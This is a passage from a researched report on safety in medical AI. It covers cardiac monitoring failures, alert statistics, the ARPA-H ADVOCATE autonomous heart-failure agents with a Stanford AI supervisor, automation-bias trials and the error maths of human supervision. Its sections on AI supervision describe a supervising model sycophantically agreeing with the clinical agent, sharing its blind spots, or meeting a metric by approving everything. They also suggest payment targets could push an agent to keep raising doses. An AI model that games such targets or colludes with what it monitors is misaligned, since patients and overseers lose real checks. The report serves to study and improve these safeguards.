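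The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024) attributes the failure to a disabled analysis step and classifies the cause as "use error". Philips (2025) calls it a software configuration issue that Philips found through its own surveillance. The algorithm had recognised dangerous rhythms and technicians were available to confirm them, but the connection between the two had failed. A service without technicians would have one fewer connection that could fail, but a similar configuration error could just as easily stop its reports from reaching physicians.

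Fixing the problem also depended on people noticing a message. Philips wrote to its customers on 18 December 2024, and the FDA announced the correction on 13 January 2025, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Philips Corrects Monitoring Service Application For Mobile Cardiac Outpatient Telemetry* (2025). Clinics had to log in to a website and choose which patients' recordings Philips should process again. Any urgent event this revealed appeared in a summary report, and Philips did not notify the clinic through its usual channels. Philips also left it to clinics to tell patients, and someone monitored in July 2022 could have changed doctors or developed dementia by then.

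A different fault affected iRhythm's telemetry patch, the Zio AT. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2023) describes a limit of 500 automatically detected events and 100 triggered by the patient, after which the patch stopped transmitting. FDA inspectors (2022) recorded 28 complaints since June 2019 about serious episodes that doctors did not learn of while the patient was wearing the device. One doctor had asked for immediate notification but learned of a patient's fatal rhythm eight days later. These were inspectors' observations, not final findings, and the company maintained that the limit was a design feature, not a defect. Medical Device Network's *iRhythm secures 510(k) clearance for Zio device updates after FDA warning* reports that the FDA later cleared changes to the device.

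Such a limit affects patients with the most abnormal recordings first. If the software detects 50 episodes a day in someone with frequent atrial fibrillation, the patch will reach the limit of 500 after 10 days and will not transmit an episode of ventricular tachycardia on day 11. False detections also count toward the limit, so too many of them early in the recording can prevent a true alert later.

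### Why missing alerts are hard to notice

A missing alert is harder to notice than a wrong one because no one receives a tracing to check, and doctors expect to hear nothing about most patients. Patients are no more likely to notice. iRhythm's manual told them that the patch and its transmitter do not flash or make noise when working normally, but the device also gave them no sign when it had reached its limit.

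In a blog post, *Artificial Intelligence for Direct-To-Physician Reporting of Ambulatory Electrocardiography - Behind the paper*, Johnson and three co-investigators explain that they designed their software to tolerate some false findings because a cardiologist can correct them, whereas a missed arrhythmia may never be discovered. This is a good reason to favour sensitivity in the algorithm, but even a very sensitive algorithm does not protect patients if no one acts on its findings.

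A single clinic is unlikely to discover a fault that blocks some of its urgent alerts. In an invented example, a clinic monitors 10 new patients a week, each with a 10% chance of an urgent alert. Even when everything works, about 35% of weeks pass without one. If a fault then blocks a third of the alerts, the average falls from one a week to 0.67, which nobody would notice for months. A monitoring company with 1,000 new patients a week would see its alerts fall from about 100 to 67, far more than chance would explain. The company can therefore detect the fault, and it should compare the number of alerts it sends with the number it expects.

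### How many alerts are true

Sending every suspicious finding to a doctor is not a solution, because most alerts about a rare condition are false even when the test is good. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly leaves alone. The share of alerts that are true also depends on prevalence, the proportion of people who have the condition:

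share true = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

For 10,000 patients and a test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the formula gives:

| Prevalence | True alerts | False alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 400 | 83% |

DeepRhythmAI had a specificity of 98.2% for ventricular tachycardia, but the rhythm was so rare that only 27% of its positive findings were correct.

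The formula also helps estimate the benefit of a human check. Suppose a technician reviews the 590 alerts in the first row, rejects 90% of the false ones and keeps 95% of the true ones. The doctor then receives about 140 alerts, of which 64% are true, but the technician has dismissed a real arrhythmia in about five patients. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the arrhythmia is and how carefully the doctor would have read all 590 alerts.

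Staff who receive many false alarms may begin to respond more slowly or dismiss alerts without looking, which clinicians call alarm fatigue. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* links the volume of data from continuous monitors to tired clinicians and incomplete review. Software can reduce this load by filtering episodes. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* describes a Medtronic system for implanted monitors that hides from clinicians the episodes it classifies as false. This reduces useless alerts, but clinicians won't be alerted to any real arrhythmia the filter hides, so the service needs to check what the filter removes.

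### True findings that may not help

Atrial fibrillation is common in old age, so an alert for it is more likely to be true at 85 than at 50. Even a true alert can lead to unnecessary tests and treatment in older patients, because the finding may be unimportant. Anticoagulants lower the risk of stroke from atrial fibrillation but make bleeding more likely, and it is unclear whether the benefit outweighs the risk for a frail person with a single 30-second episode. *Multimodal Characterization of Atrial Fibrillation* cautions that detection does not improve outcomes unless evidence-based care follows.

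More sensitive software will produce more incidental findings. Johnson, McIntyre and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of indication-relevant and incidental arrhythmias on ambulatory ECG recordings*, separated findings relevant to the reason for monitoring from incidental ones in the same patients. Among patients monitored for a suspected fast or irregular rhythm, DeepRhythmAI detected 98.5% of the incidental arrhythmias and the technicians detected 49.2%. An incidental finding might be a pause of just over two seconds in someone with palpitations. It could reveal a problem that needs a pacemaker or lead to months of appointments for something that would never have caused symptoms.

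The benefit was also large. Among patients monitored for fainting or dizziness, the software detected relevant arrhythmias in 115 per 1,000 recordings, compared with 64 for the technicians. Relying on missed arrhythmias is a poor way to prevent overtreatment. Before ordering the monitor, the doctor could instead ask which findings would change the patient's care and whether the patient would accept an anticoagulant or a pacemaker.

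### Checks a monitoring service needs

Each device should send a regular message confirming that it is working, which engineers call a heartbeat signal. If the messages stop, staff should contact the patient, who may simply have left the transmitter in another room. The signal is useful only if somebody acts when it stops. iRhythm's system created a ticket when a transmitter had been out of contact for 4 or 24 hours, but FDA inspectors found that the company had failed to treat such reports as complaints.

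To detect a fault like the one at Philips, a service could send a test recording of a known dangerous rhythm through the whole chain every day and confirm that the alert reaches a person. A periodic signal that the patch is working would not have exposed the Philips fault, because the recordings were arriving. The test must follow the same route as patients' data and cover each type of event, since a fault may affect only some types.

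Human readers should also audit a random sample of recordings in which the software flagged nothing. If 44 in 1,000 of these contain a missed critical arrhythmia, an audit of 100 has about a 99% chance of finding at least one. If the rate is 3 in 1,000, the chance is only about 26%. The service should therefore pool results over months, and it should include extra recordings from people over 80 and people with pacemakers. Auditors need the original recordings because the software's processed findings could omit the same events that never reached the doctors.

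Every urgent alert needs a named person to receive it and a deputy who takes over if that person does not acknowledge it within a set time. If an alert goes to a shared inbox, each member of staff may assume that a colleague has dealt with it. The recipient should know how to reach the patient and, if the patient has dementia or lives alone, a relative or carer who can check on them. The recipient also needs to know any limits on treatment, because an ambulance may be the wrong response for someone who has chosen to stay at home.

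## An autonomous AI agent for heart failure: the ADVOCATE programme

When a heart monitor detects an abnormal rhythm, a doctor still decides whether to change the patient's medicines. A US government programme called ADVOCATE is paying companies to automate much of that decision for people with heart failure. In heart failure, the heart cannot pump enough blood, or can do so only at abnormally high pressure, and fluid often collects in the lungs and legs.

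The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds ambitious medical technology, invited proposals on 13 January 2026 and announced six teams on 9 September. It has committed up to $33.7 million in the first year of a $62.7 million programme. Three companies are building competing AI agents, Stanford University is building a separate AI to supervise them, and Duke University and the health system Kaiser Permanente will test the technology. The companies must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months of the award, by about September 2028. The announcements so far describe plans and contain no results from heart failure patients.

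### What the agent may do alone

A doctor would prescribe the agent to a patient, who would talk to it by phone or through an app. ARPA-H's solicitation, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), describes an agent that combines the patient's own reports with medical records and readings from home devices. It should answer questions, suggest diagnoses, rearrange appointments and advise on diet and exercise. It should also manage prescriptions by itself, including changes to existing ones. The original plan covered several heart conditions, but Apadula reports in *ARPA-H's ADVOCATE Program* that an amendment narrowed it to heart failure.

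Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the programme, wants the technology to do essentially everything a clinician can do over the phone, according to TechTarget's *Inside HHS's AI push*. That would still exclude what a clinician learns by pressing a swollen ankle or watching a patient stand up.

The solicitation distinguishes between autonomous functions and semi-autonomous ones, which the agent carries out with the clinical team, but it sets no numbered levels of autonomy. In the AMA's classification, an agent that changes a prescription without waiting for anyone would probably be at Level III, the highest. The agent must pass urgent cases to a person, and health systems must require a clinician's approval in high-risk scenarios, but ARPA-H leaves the health systems to propose where those boundaries lie. ARPA-H also hopes that the agents will eventually prescribe new medicines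 and make diagnoses, which TechTarget describes as high-risk functions, so the approval requirement cannot cover every high-risk function.

Applicants had a reason to propose few approvals. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* states that "more automation is preferred", and Apadula reports that the agency made a high degree of automation a primary criterion for choosing teams.

The argument for letting the agent act alone is that there are too few clinicians to approve everything it does. The need for speed does not explain this preference. A defibrillator has seconds to act, but doctors raise heart failure medicines over weeks or months, and most increases can wait a day for approval.

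### Error limits and study stages

The programme lasts 39 months. In the first year, the teams build prototypes, and evaluators from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory test them on synthetic patients. In the second year, people use the agents in real or simulated cases, and the evaluators compare the agents with cardiologists. ARPA-H can drop teams after each round. Health systems then have 15 months to run studies that randomise patients to the agent or to usual care. The solicitation sets these thresholds:

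| Measure | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's diagnosis, treatment, reasoning and empathy | No worse than cardiologists, on synthetic data | No worse than cardiologists, with simulated patients |
| Agent's actions that are appropriate | Over 85% | Over 95% |
| Agent's triage that is appropriate | Over 85% | Over 95% |
| Agent's serious errors | Under 5% | Under 3% |
| Supervisor's ability to judge the agent's accuracy | Over 85% | Over 95% |
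| Supervisor's assessment of urgency and risk | Over 90% | Over 97% |

The 3% limit on serious errors is hard to interpret because the table of metrics does not specify what it is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of treatment decisions, and 1,000 patients each need 10 decisions a year, an agent just within the limit could make almost 300 serious errors a year. Cardiologists make serious errors too, so the evaluators should publish the agent's and cardiologists' error rates for the same cases.

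The supervisor's target has a different weakness if evaluators define it as the share of decisions that the supervisor correctly classifies as safe or seriously wrong. If 3% of decisions are seriously wrong, a supervisor that approved everything would be right 97% of the time and pass. Evaluators should instead measure the share of serious errors the supervisor catches and how many sound decisions it stops.

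The FDA applications are due just before the large randomised studies begin, so they will have to rely on earlier, probably smaller studies. Atman Health (2026), one of the three companies, plans to run the software silently, in shadow mode, in a single-centre study and to apply at month 12 for permission to test the system as an investigational device. Pennic (2026) reports that UpDoc, another of the companies, will run clinical trials under the same kind of permission.

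The randomised studies will record hospital admissions, emergency visits, cardiovascular deaths and serious adverse events. ARPA-H wants older adults to be adequately represented, but these outcomes, like those of many earlier trials, do not include cognition or daily activities. A broken hip would count as a serious adverse event, but the results might not show that a patient has stopped leaving the house because standing makes her dizzy.

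Duke University School of Medicine's *DCRI to Lead National Consortium to Advance Safe, Scalable AI* describes a test network of five health systems with large rural populations. The project's technical lead, the cardiologist Manesh Patel, says AI in medicine has "great promise but little proof" and wants these tools tested as rigorously as drugs.

### Rules around a language model

A language model can give a fluent answer that is wrong, and two of the three companies do not let theirs make the final treatment decisions. Atman Health uses a language model to interpret records and talk to patients, and a separate rule engine to make clinical decisions. The engine contains more than 9,000 clinical criteria and 6,900 profiles for adjusting doses. It checks for reasons not to give a drug before it proposes one, and it records the logic and evidence behind each recommendation. People wrote the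 engine's rules, whereas the sepsis policies were learned from data. The same inputs always produce the same recommendation from the engine.

According to ARPA-H, UpDoc has a rule system, built by clinicians, that checks every action the AI proposes against approved protocols before the action takes effect. If the AI proposes doubling a dose, for example, the rules might check the diagnosis, the time since the last change, and the latest blood pressure, potassium and kidney results. If one check failed, the order would not go through and a clinician could review it. Even if the language model's assessment of the patient were badly wrong, it could not order a dose that the protocol forbids.

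The third company, Tempus AI, which will receive up to $9.5 million, is extending its patient app, Olivia. The new system will monitor patients continuously and run a deeper analysis when it detects a meaningful change. Tempus calls the planned agent a "fully autonomous member of the clinical team". Neither its announcement nor ARPA-H's summary mentions a separate rule layer, although the product may have one.

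A gate that only blocks bad actions cannot help if the language model fails to propose a necessary one, for example after a patient mentions that she fainted. A rule engine that makes the decisions itself, like Atman's, could respond to the faint, but only if the language model recorded it.

Both designs therefore depend on how accurately the model turns conversation into data. An older patient may say that she comes over "a bit funny" when she gets up. Each time the model records this as tiredness instead of dizziness on standing, the engine will apply its rules correctly but to the wrong symptom. Developers should test this step with recordings of people who are hard of hearing, describe symptoms vaguely or have dementia, and compare the model's entries with those of a clinician who listened to the same call.

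UpDoc already has a simpler product to build on. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes software that gives adults with type 2 diabetes insulin instructions based on their clinician's treatment plan. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, the language model handles only the conversation, and the FDA cleared the app in the same category as drug dose calculators.

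Heart failure is a much harder problem. The insulin software adjusts one kind of drug, mainly in response to blood sugar. Standard heart failure treatment combines four classes of medicine, which doctors start and increase while checking blood pressure, kidney function and other laboratory results. Rahul Deo, Atman's chief medical officer, warns that one wrong adjustment can send a patient to the emergency department with high potassium, kidney injury or an abnormal heart rhythm.

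### Can one AI supervise another?

The supervisory agent would monitor the clinical agent's conversations and decisions as they happen. It would estimate the risk and uncertainty of each, then either let it proceed or send it to a clinician. If the clinical agent's reasoning deteriorated, the supervisor would stop it and switch it to a safe mode. ARPA-H says it aims to move beyond having clinicians approve each output before it affects a patient. People would instead oversee the system ("on the loop" rather than "in the loop"), and a machine would be the first to check most decisions.

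Developers still have to work out what safe mode should do. Leaving all prescriptions unchanged for a few days would suit most patients, but not someone whose current dose has raised her potassium to a dangerous level. When the agent stops, a clinician should immediately receive a list of patients with abnormal or pending results.

Stanford's supervisor will have three stages, each using more computing power than the last. It will first filter for unusual outputs, then screen outputs against rules, and finally use an auditing agent that researches the question and gives reasons for its verdict on each claim. ARPA-H has published only this outline. If the early stages decide which cases receive the full audit, an error that looks ordinary might never receive it. For example, doubling the dose of a common heart medicine would look ordinary if that is the usual increase, even when the patient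 has recently started to fall.

Warraich expects the supervisor to be harder to develop than the clinical agent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*. One difficulty is that the two AI systems may share blind spots. ARPA-H requires the teams to develop and train them independently, partly to avoid "AI sycophancy", in which the supervisor simply agrees with the agent. But the programme does not fund new foundation models (the large, general models on which developers build), so both systems will be built on existing ones, which may have been trained on much the same text. They will also use records from the same health systems, so if nobody has recorded that a patient has stopped taking her tablets, the agent and the supervisor may both miss it.

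In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 10,000 decisions, 300 of them seriously wrong, and its supervisor normally catches 95% of such errors. If the two systems fail independently, 15 errors reach patients. But if 100 of the 300 errors result from information missing from the record, which the supervisor cannot detect, it misses those 100 and 5% of the other 200, so 110 errors reach patients, about seven times as many.

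Using an AI supervisor is still reasonable because it can check every decision at any hour, and checking a dose against a kidney result is easier than planning a treatment. Simple rules can also catch errors that two language models would both miss. The supervisor should therefore be good at finding forbidden combinations, contradictions in the record and gradual changes in the agent's behaviour.

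The supervisor cannot replace new information from outside the system. A health system could have a nurse or pharmacist phone a random sample of patients each week, including some for whom the supervisor approved the agent's decisions, and ask what they are taking and how they feel. Evaluators could also plant known errors in test cases, including facts left out of the record, and measure how often the agent and supervisor both miss the same error, which separate results for each would not show.

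### The case for access

Atman Health cites a 2024 analysis that found no practising cardiologist in 1,454 of the 3,143 US counties (46%). According to Empirical Health's *The government wants AI doctors*, the average round trip to the nearest cardiologist from those counties is 87 miles. Effective heart failure medicines are also underused. Atman Health reports that in major registries, only about 1% of eligible patients took target doses of at least three of the four main classes.

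Some of those patients, especially the oldest, could not tolerate higher doses or were right not to want them. But such cases are unlikely to explain a figure as low as 1%. For many patients, the realistic alternative to an AI agent is a prescription that nobody reviews for months, which can also do harm.

ARPA-H's financial claims deserve less weight. The agency projects savings of $28 billion a year in heart failure, and in January it projected savings of $55 billion a year across chronic cardiovascular disease. Neither announcement explains how the agency calculated its figure.

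Professional bodies differ in emphasis. Fierce Healthcare reports that the American Heart Association supports the programme but does not see AI as a replacement for clinicians. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, accepts that AI could help doctors reach more patients, but says autonomous heart care without clear physician oversight raises serious safety concerns.

Trials with clinicians in charge show that closer attention can help. STRONG-HF, published in 2022, randomised 1,078 patients, with an average age of 63, who were leaving hospital after acute heart failure. In one group, doctors aimed for full doses of heart failure drugs within two weeks and checked patients often. Within 180 days, 15.2% of that group had died or returned to hospital with heart failure, compared with 23.3% under usual care. The trial stopped early, which may exaggerate the benefit, and it excluded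 anyone over 85.

In TIM-HF2, a German trial of 1,571 patients with an average age of 70, doctors and nurses monitored home readings around the clock. Monitored patients lost 4.9% of their days over a year to death or unplanned cardiovascular admissions, compared with 6.6% under usual care. The result supports remote care by clinicians but does not show that it would work without them.

The evidence is less encouraging for the very old. The TIME-CHF trial randomised 499 patients aged 60 or over to treatment guided by symptoms alone or by symptoms and a blood marker of heart strain. Using the marker led doctors to prescribe more medicine, but it improved outcomes only in patients under 75. The marker may therefore be a poor guide to dosing in older patients.

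UpDoc's founders have tested automated dose changes, but only for insulin. In their randomised trial at Stanford, voice software guided 16 people with type 2 diabetes through dose changes at home, while another 16 received standard care. After eight weeks, 81% of the software group had reached their blood sugar goal, compared with 25% of the standard-care group. The participants' average age was 55, and the trial was far too small to detect rare harms.

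ADVOCATE's comparison with usual care will not show whether the AI itself is needed, because patients in the agent group will also have much more frequent contact. A third group, in which nurses or pharmacists follow the same protocol by phone, would separate the effect of the AI from that of frequent contact. If those patients did as well as the agent group, health systems would have to decide whether they could recruit and pay enough staff.

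Payment could also influence the agents' behaviour. In November 2026, Atman Health (2026) appointed advisers including Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA. Another adviser, the economist Ariel Stern, points to a new Medicare payment model that rewards providers when patients reach health goals, and argues that autonomous systems have a natural advantage under it. But if payment depended on a blood pressure or dose target, a company would earn more by continuing to increase doses that a geriatrician would leave unchanged.

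### An 84-year-old whose next dose is due

An invented patient, a woman of 84, has a heart that pumps weakly, chronic kidney disease and early dementia. She lives alone, with a daughter nearby. She takes sacubitril-valsartan, which can prevent hospital admissions and prolong life but also lowers blood pressure and can raise potassium. Her dose is 49/51 mg twice a day, and the next scheduled step is to double it to the target of 97/103 mg.

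Suppose the protocol allows the increase if seated systolic pressure (the upper number) is at least 100 mmHg, potassium is no higher than 5.0 mmol/L and kidney filtration is at least 30 mL a minute. Her values are 118, 4.8 and 38, so she passes every check. But her systolic pressure drops to 94 when she stands, and her home cuff has only been used while she was sitting. The fall of 24 mmHg meets the usual definition of orthostatic hypotension, a drop of at least 20, and explains her dizziness.

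| Point in treatment | What the agent could do | What a person should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Explain how it works and practise a call | Whether she can use it safely, and who will help her |
| Before the increase | Ask about dizziness, falls and missed tablets, and request a standing reading | What is causing the dizziness, and which medicine to change |
| Choosing the dose | Set out the options in plain language | Whether she has capacity for this choice and, with her or her surrogate, which risk to accept |
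| One to two weeks after an increase | Arrange blood tests and postpone any further increase if a result is abnormal | Whether to reduce or stop a medicine |
| After a fall, new confusion or a hospital stay | Alert a named clinician at once | Whether the target dose is still a sensible goal |

The dizziness does not automatically rule out the higher dose. She may be taking more of a diuretic (a drug that removes fluid) than she now needs, and reducing it might stop the dizziness and allow the higher dose of the heart medicine. But reducing it too far could cause fluid to build up in her lungs. Before deciding, a clinician would want to examine her for signs of excess fluid and review all her medicines, including any that another doctor prescribed for sleep or bladder trouble.

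Her dementia creates another hazard. Suppose she forgets half her tablets. The agent receives an acceptable seated pressure reading and doubles the dose, as if she were taking all of it. A week later, her daughter starts filling a pillbox and makes sure she takes every tablet. The amount she swallows has quadrupled, although the recorded dose has only doubled. Before any increase, someone should count the remaining tablets or check how often the pharmacy has supplied them.

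She may still have the capacity to decide, and a clinician should explain the choice at a time of day when she thinks clearly. She might accept more dizziness to avoid another hospital stay, or prefer a lower dose that lets her walk to church. The agent could record her preference and remind the next clinician of it, but it should not infer that preference from her polite agreement on the phone.

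The agent could safely have more freedom to delay a dose increase than to make one, because a short delay usually does little harm and gives a clinician time to respond. Stopping an established medicine is riskier because her heart failure could worsen, but if a blood test showed dangerously high potassium, waiting for a routine appointment would be unsafe. Her clinician should agree an emergency plan in advance, which might allow the agent to tell her to skip the next dose while it calls an on-duty clinician and her daughter.

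A robust 66-year-old with normal kidney function, no dizziness and a reliable memory might need a clinician's decision only at enrolment and when a result is abnormal. If the agent handled routine dose increases for such patients, the clinic could use the time saved for a home visit to the 84-year-old.

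## Whether clinicians catch the machine's mistakes, and who answers for them

Requiring a clinician to approve an AI agent's dose changes protects patients only if the clinician notices the wrong ones. Automation bias makes this harder, because people tend to accept a machine's output over other evidence or to miss problems it fails to flag. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita examine the roles of the user, the technical design and the organisation in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. The same doctor may therefore supervise well in one hospital and badly in another.

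### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a language model's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Half the doctors received unaltered suggestions, while the other half received suggestions in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

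Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If these scores average all six cases, and the sound advice helped both groups equally, the drop in the three cases with flawed advice was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect on those who read the bad advice may therefore have been larger. The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so we cannot tell whether flawed advice was worse than none.

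A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy with 72 doctors trained in AI and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Again, three of six suggestions contained serious planted errors. One group also received a reminder of the model's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. That group scored 7.6 points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rating was the average verdict of three other language models from different developers, so it would probably help least with errors that language models share.

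Explanations of a model's predictions seem to help clinicians catch its mistakes only a little. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models. The clinicians' accuracy fell by more than 11 points without explanations and by about nine points with them.

These experiments apply best to a clinician who reviews an AI agent's proposals one by one, as in heart failure care. They apply less well to a closed loop, where the supervisor has no written answer to judge and must notice unprompted that something is wrong. The planted errors were also far more frequent than a hospital would tolerate. People who have seen a machine be right several hundred times in a row may check it less carefully than these doctors did. If so, the trials underestimate the problem.

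### Doctors who could stop the dose

One simulator study comes much closer to bedside control. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour. A screen then showed doses that the researchers had made up but presented as an AI system's recommendations. Four were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. Finally, the doctors said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically.

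The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The study's summary reports 92% for unsafe recommendations, but this includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion without stopping the treatment. Asking for help is sensible as long as someone senior is available before the drug takes effect. Junior doctors asked more often than senior ones (70% against 28%).

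Eye-tracking glasses worked for half the doctors. Those doctors looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the recommendation was unsafe, but paid no extra attention to the AI's explanations, the patient's monitor or the chart. They apparently recognised an extreme dose by comparing it with what they would have given. Doctors can catch gross errors this way, but could miss a dose that looks ordinary and is wrong for the particular patient.

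Other conditions also favoured the doctors, who had no time pressure, knew that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively, and answered a direct question about each dose. A blood-pressure controller may change the dose hundreds of times in two hours, which is too often to ask a doctor about each change. The 83% is therefore better evidence about approving large, occasional changes than about watching a closed loop.

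Few studies have directly tested people supervising closed loops. Rinehart, Alexander and colleagues (2011), in *Fluid resuscitation based on dynamic predictors of fluid responsiveness*, asked 20 anaesthetists to treat a simulated patient who lost two litres of blood in 20 minutes. A week later, the anaesthetists repeated the case while a closed-loop system gave the fluid and the simulator ignored their fluid orders. The system responded to the bleeding earlier than they had. But the anaesthetists did not know it was there, so the study does not test whether people can supervise such a system.

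In a proper test, researchers would tell clinicians that the loop is running, damp the pressure signal halfway through the case, and measure how long the clinicians take to notice and how well they then take over. In laboratory simulations of supervisory control, people had trouble returning to manual work after using the most highly automated aid, and became complacent with less automated aids as well.

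### What happens to the skill

Supervisors also need to be able to do the task themselves if the machine fails. The best-known evidence that they may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software at the end of 2021. The centres used the software on some days and not on others, following a trial schedule. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

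The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After they began using it, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. The difference of six percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to the software become less focused and less motivated without it.

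The study was not randomised, though. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The investigators had no record of how long the endoscopists spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

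Another of their results points the same way. In the second period, endoscopists working with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% without it in the first. In earlier randomised trials, AI had raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points, which would have brought the rate above 36%. Lost skill could explain some of that shortfall, but so could a change in patients or working conditions that affected every examination.

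The six-point figure is a poor guide to how much skill an intensive care nurse would lose, because finding a polyp is a visual task and adjusting a drip is not. The general risk still applies, since a nurse who rarely adjusts norepinephrine by hand gets less practice for when the controller fails. Occasional manual shifts may not be enough to prevent this, as the Polish endoscopists' results fell even though they still worked without AI on many days. Hospitals should therefore test manual skills from time to time.

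### When supervision reduces errors

Supervision can also add errors, because people sometimes override a machine that is right. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the supervisor catches and corrects, and *o* the share of its correct actions that the supervisor wrongly overrides. The error rate after supervision is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

The first term is the machine errors that get through, and the second is the errors the supervisor adds. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions with *e* = 2%, *c* = 50% and *o* = 3%. It makes 20 errors, and the supervisor catches 10 of them. She also overrides about 29 of the 980 correct decisions. That leaves about 39 errors instead of 20, which raises the error rate from 2% to about 3.9%.

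Supervision lowers the error rate only if the supervisor corrects more errors than she introduces, which requires *ec* to be greater than (1 − *e*)*o*. In this example, her wrongful override rate would have to be below about 1%. At a rate of 3%, she would increase the total even if she caught all 20 of the machine's errors, because she would add 29. If the machine made 100 errors, the same supervisor would reduce the total, since she would catch 50 and add 27. A supervisor who reduces errors when a hospital buys its software may therefore increase them after the software improves.

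A doctor who stops a safe dose has not necessarily made an error, because they may well replace it with another safe dose. The doctors in Festor and colleagues' study prescribed widely different doses for the same patient. If 2% of recommendations were unsafe, putting the study's figures of 83% and 29% straight into the formula would count every stopped safe dose as an error and give an error rate of almost 29% after supervision. If only one replacement in 20 were harmful, *o* would be 1.45%, and supervision would slightly reduce the error rate, from 2% to about 1.8%.

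Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. In the first example, suppose each machine error is a dangerous overdose that does 10 units of harm, while each wrongful override delays a useful dose and does one unit. Without supervision, the 20 errors do 200 units of harm. With supervision, the 10 remaining overdoses do 100 units and the 29 delays do 29, a total of 129. Supervision has nearly doubled the number of errors but cut the harm by about a third. But if a nurse distrusts a correct reading and switches off norepinephrine that the patient depends on, that one override could do more harm than many small dosing errors by the machine.

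Hospitals can estimate these quantities before relying on supervision. They could measure *c* by planting errors in a simulator, and *o* and the harm on each side through the independent review of rejected recommendations suggested earlier for sepsis. They should do this separately for frail patients, because a machine's overdose and a nurse's interruption are both more dangerous for them.

### What a supervisor needs

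How much a supervisor can achieve depends heavily on the task. The table compares three from earlier sections.

| | Defibrillator shock | Norepinephrine controller | Heart failure dose change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to prevent harm | Seconds | Minutes | Usually days |
| Independent information | None that arrives in time | Arm cuff, examination of the patient | Standing blood pressure, blood tests, tablet count |
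| What a person can usefully do | Choose settings, review shocks, switch the shocks off near death | Take over the infusion | Approve, change or refuse the dose |

A clinician should therefore approve the medicine change in advance, but has to supervise the shocks through the settings and later review.

Having time helps little if the supervisor has only the machine's data, as in the earlier example of the blocked arterial line. The doctors in Festor and colleagues' simulator did not go back to the monitor or chart when a recommendation was unsafe, so hospitals shouldn't rely on staff to look for a second source. The system should display a second measurement, such as a cuff reading, with every request for approval.

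Supervisors need practice with failures as well as with normal operation. Lenz's *Keeping the Patient in the Loop* (2022) summarises the FDA's draft guidance on closed-loop devices, which recommended training in which users experience complacency, automation bias and loss of awareness of what the machine is doing, and rehearse a breakdown of the automation. The draft also recommended testing how people use these devices in a clinical setting, because user errors are hard to predict. Researchers at Ohio State University studied 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses who used AI predictions to judge which remotely monitored patients would need urgent care. According to the university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, the team wants tests to include good, mediocre and poor performance by the AI. A test with only accurate software would not show how well people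 supervise it when it is wrong.

A person who notices an error must have the authority to act on it. In the mock ward, the researcher playing the nurse tried to talk each doctor out of one decision. She persuaded two, both junior, to let an unsafe dose go ahead. In a real unit, the pressure is more likely to come from a senior colleague or from a policy of following the software. Any nurse at the bedside should be able to put the controller into its fallback mode without permission. A doctor should then review the decision, without penalising the nurse if the machine was right. Making it too easy to stop the machine could raise *o*, but a safe fallback keeps most mistaken stops from doing much harm.

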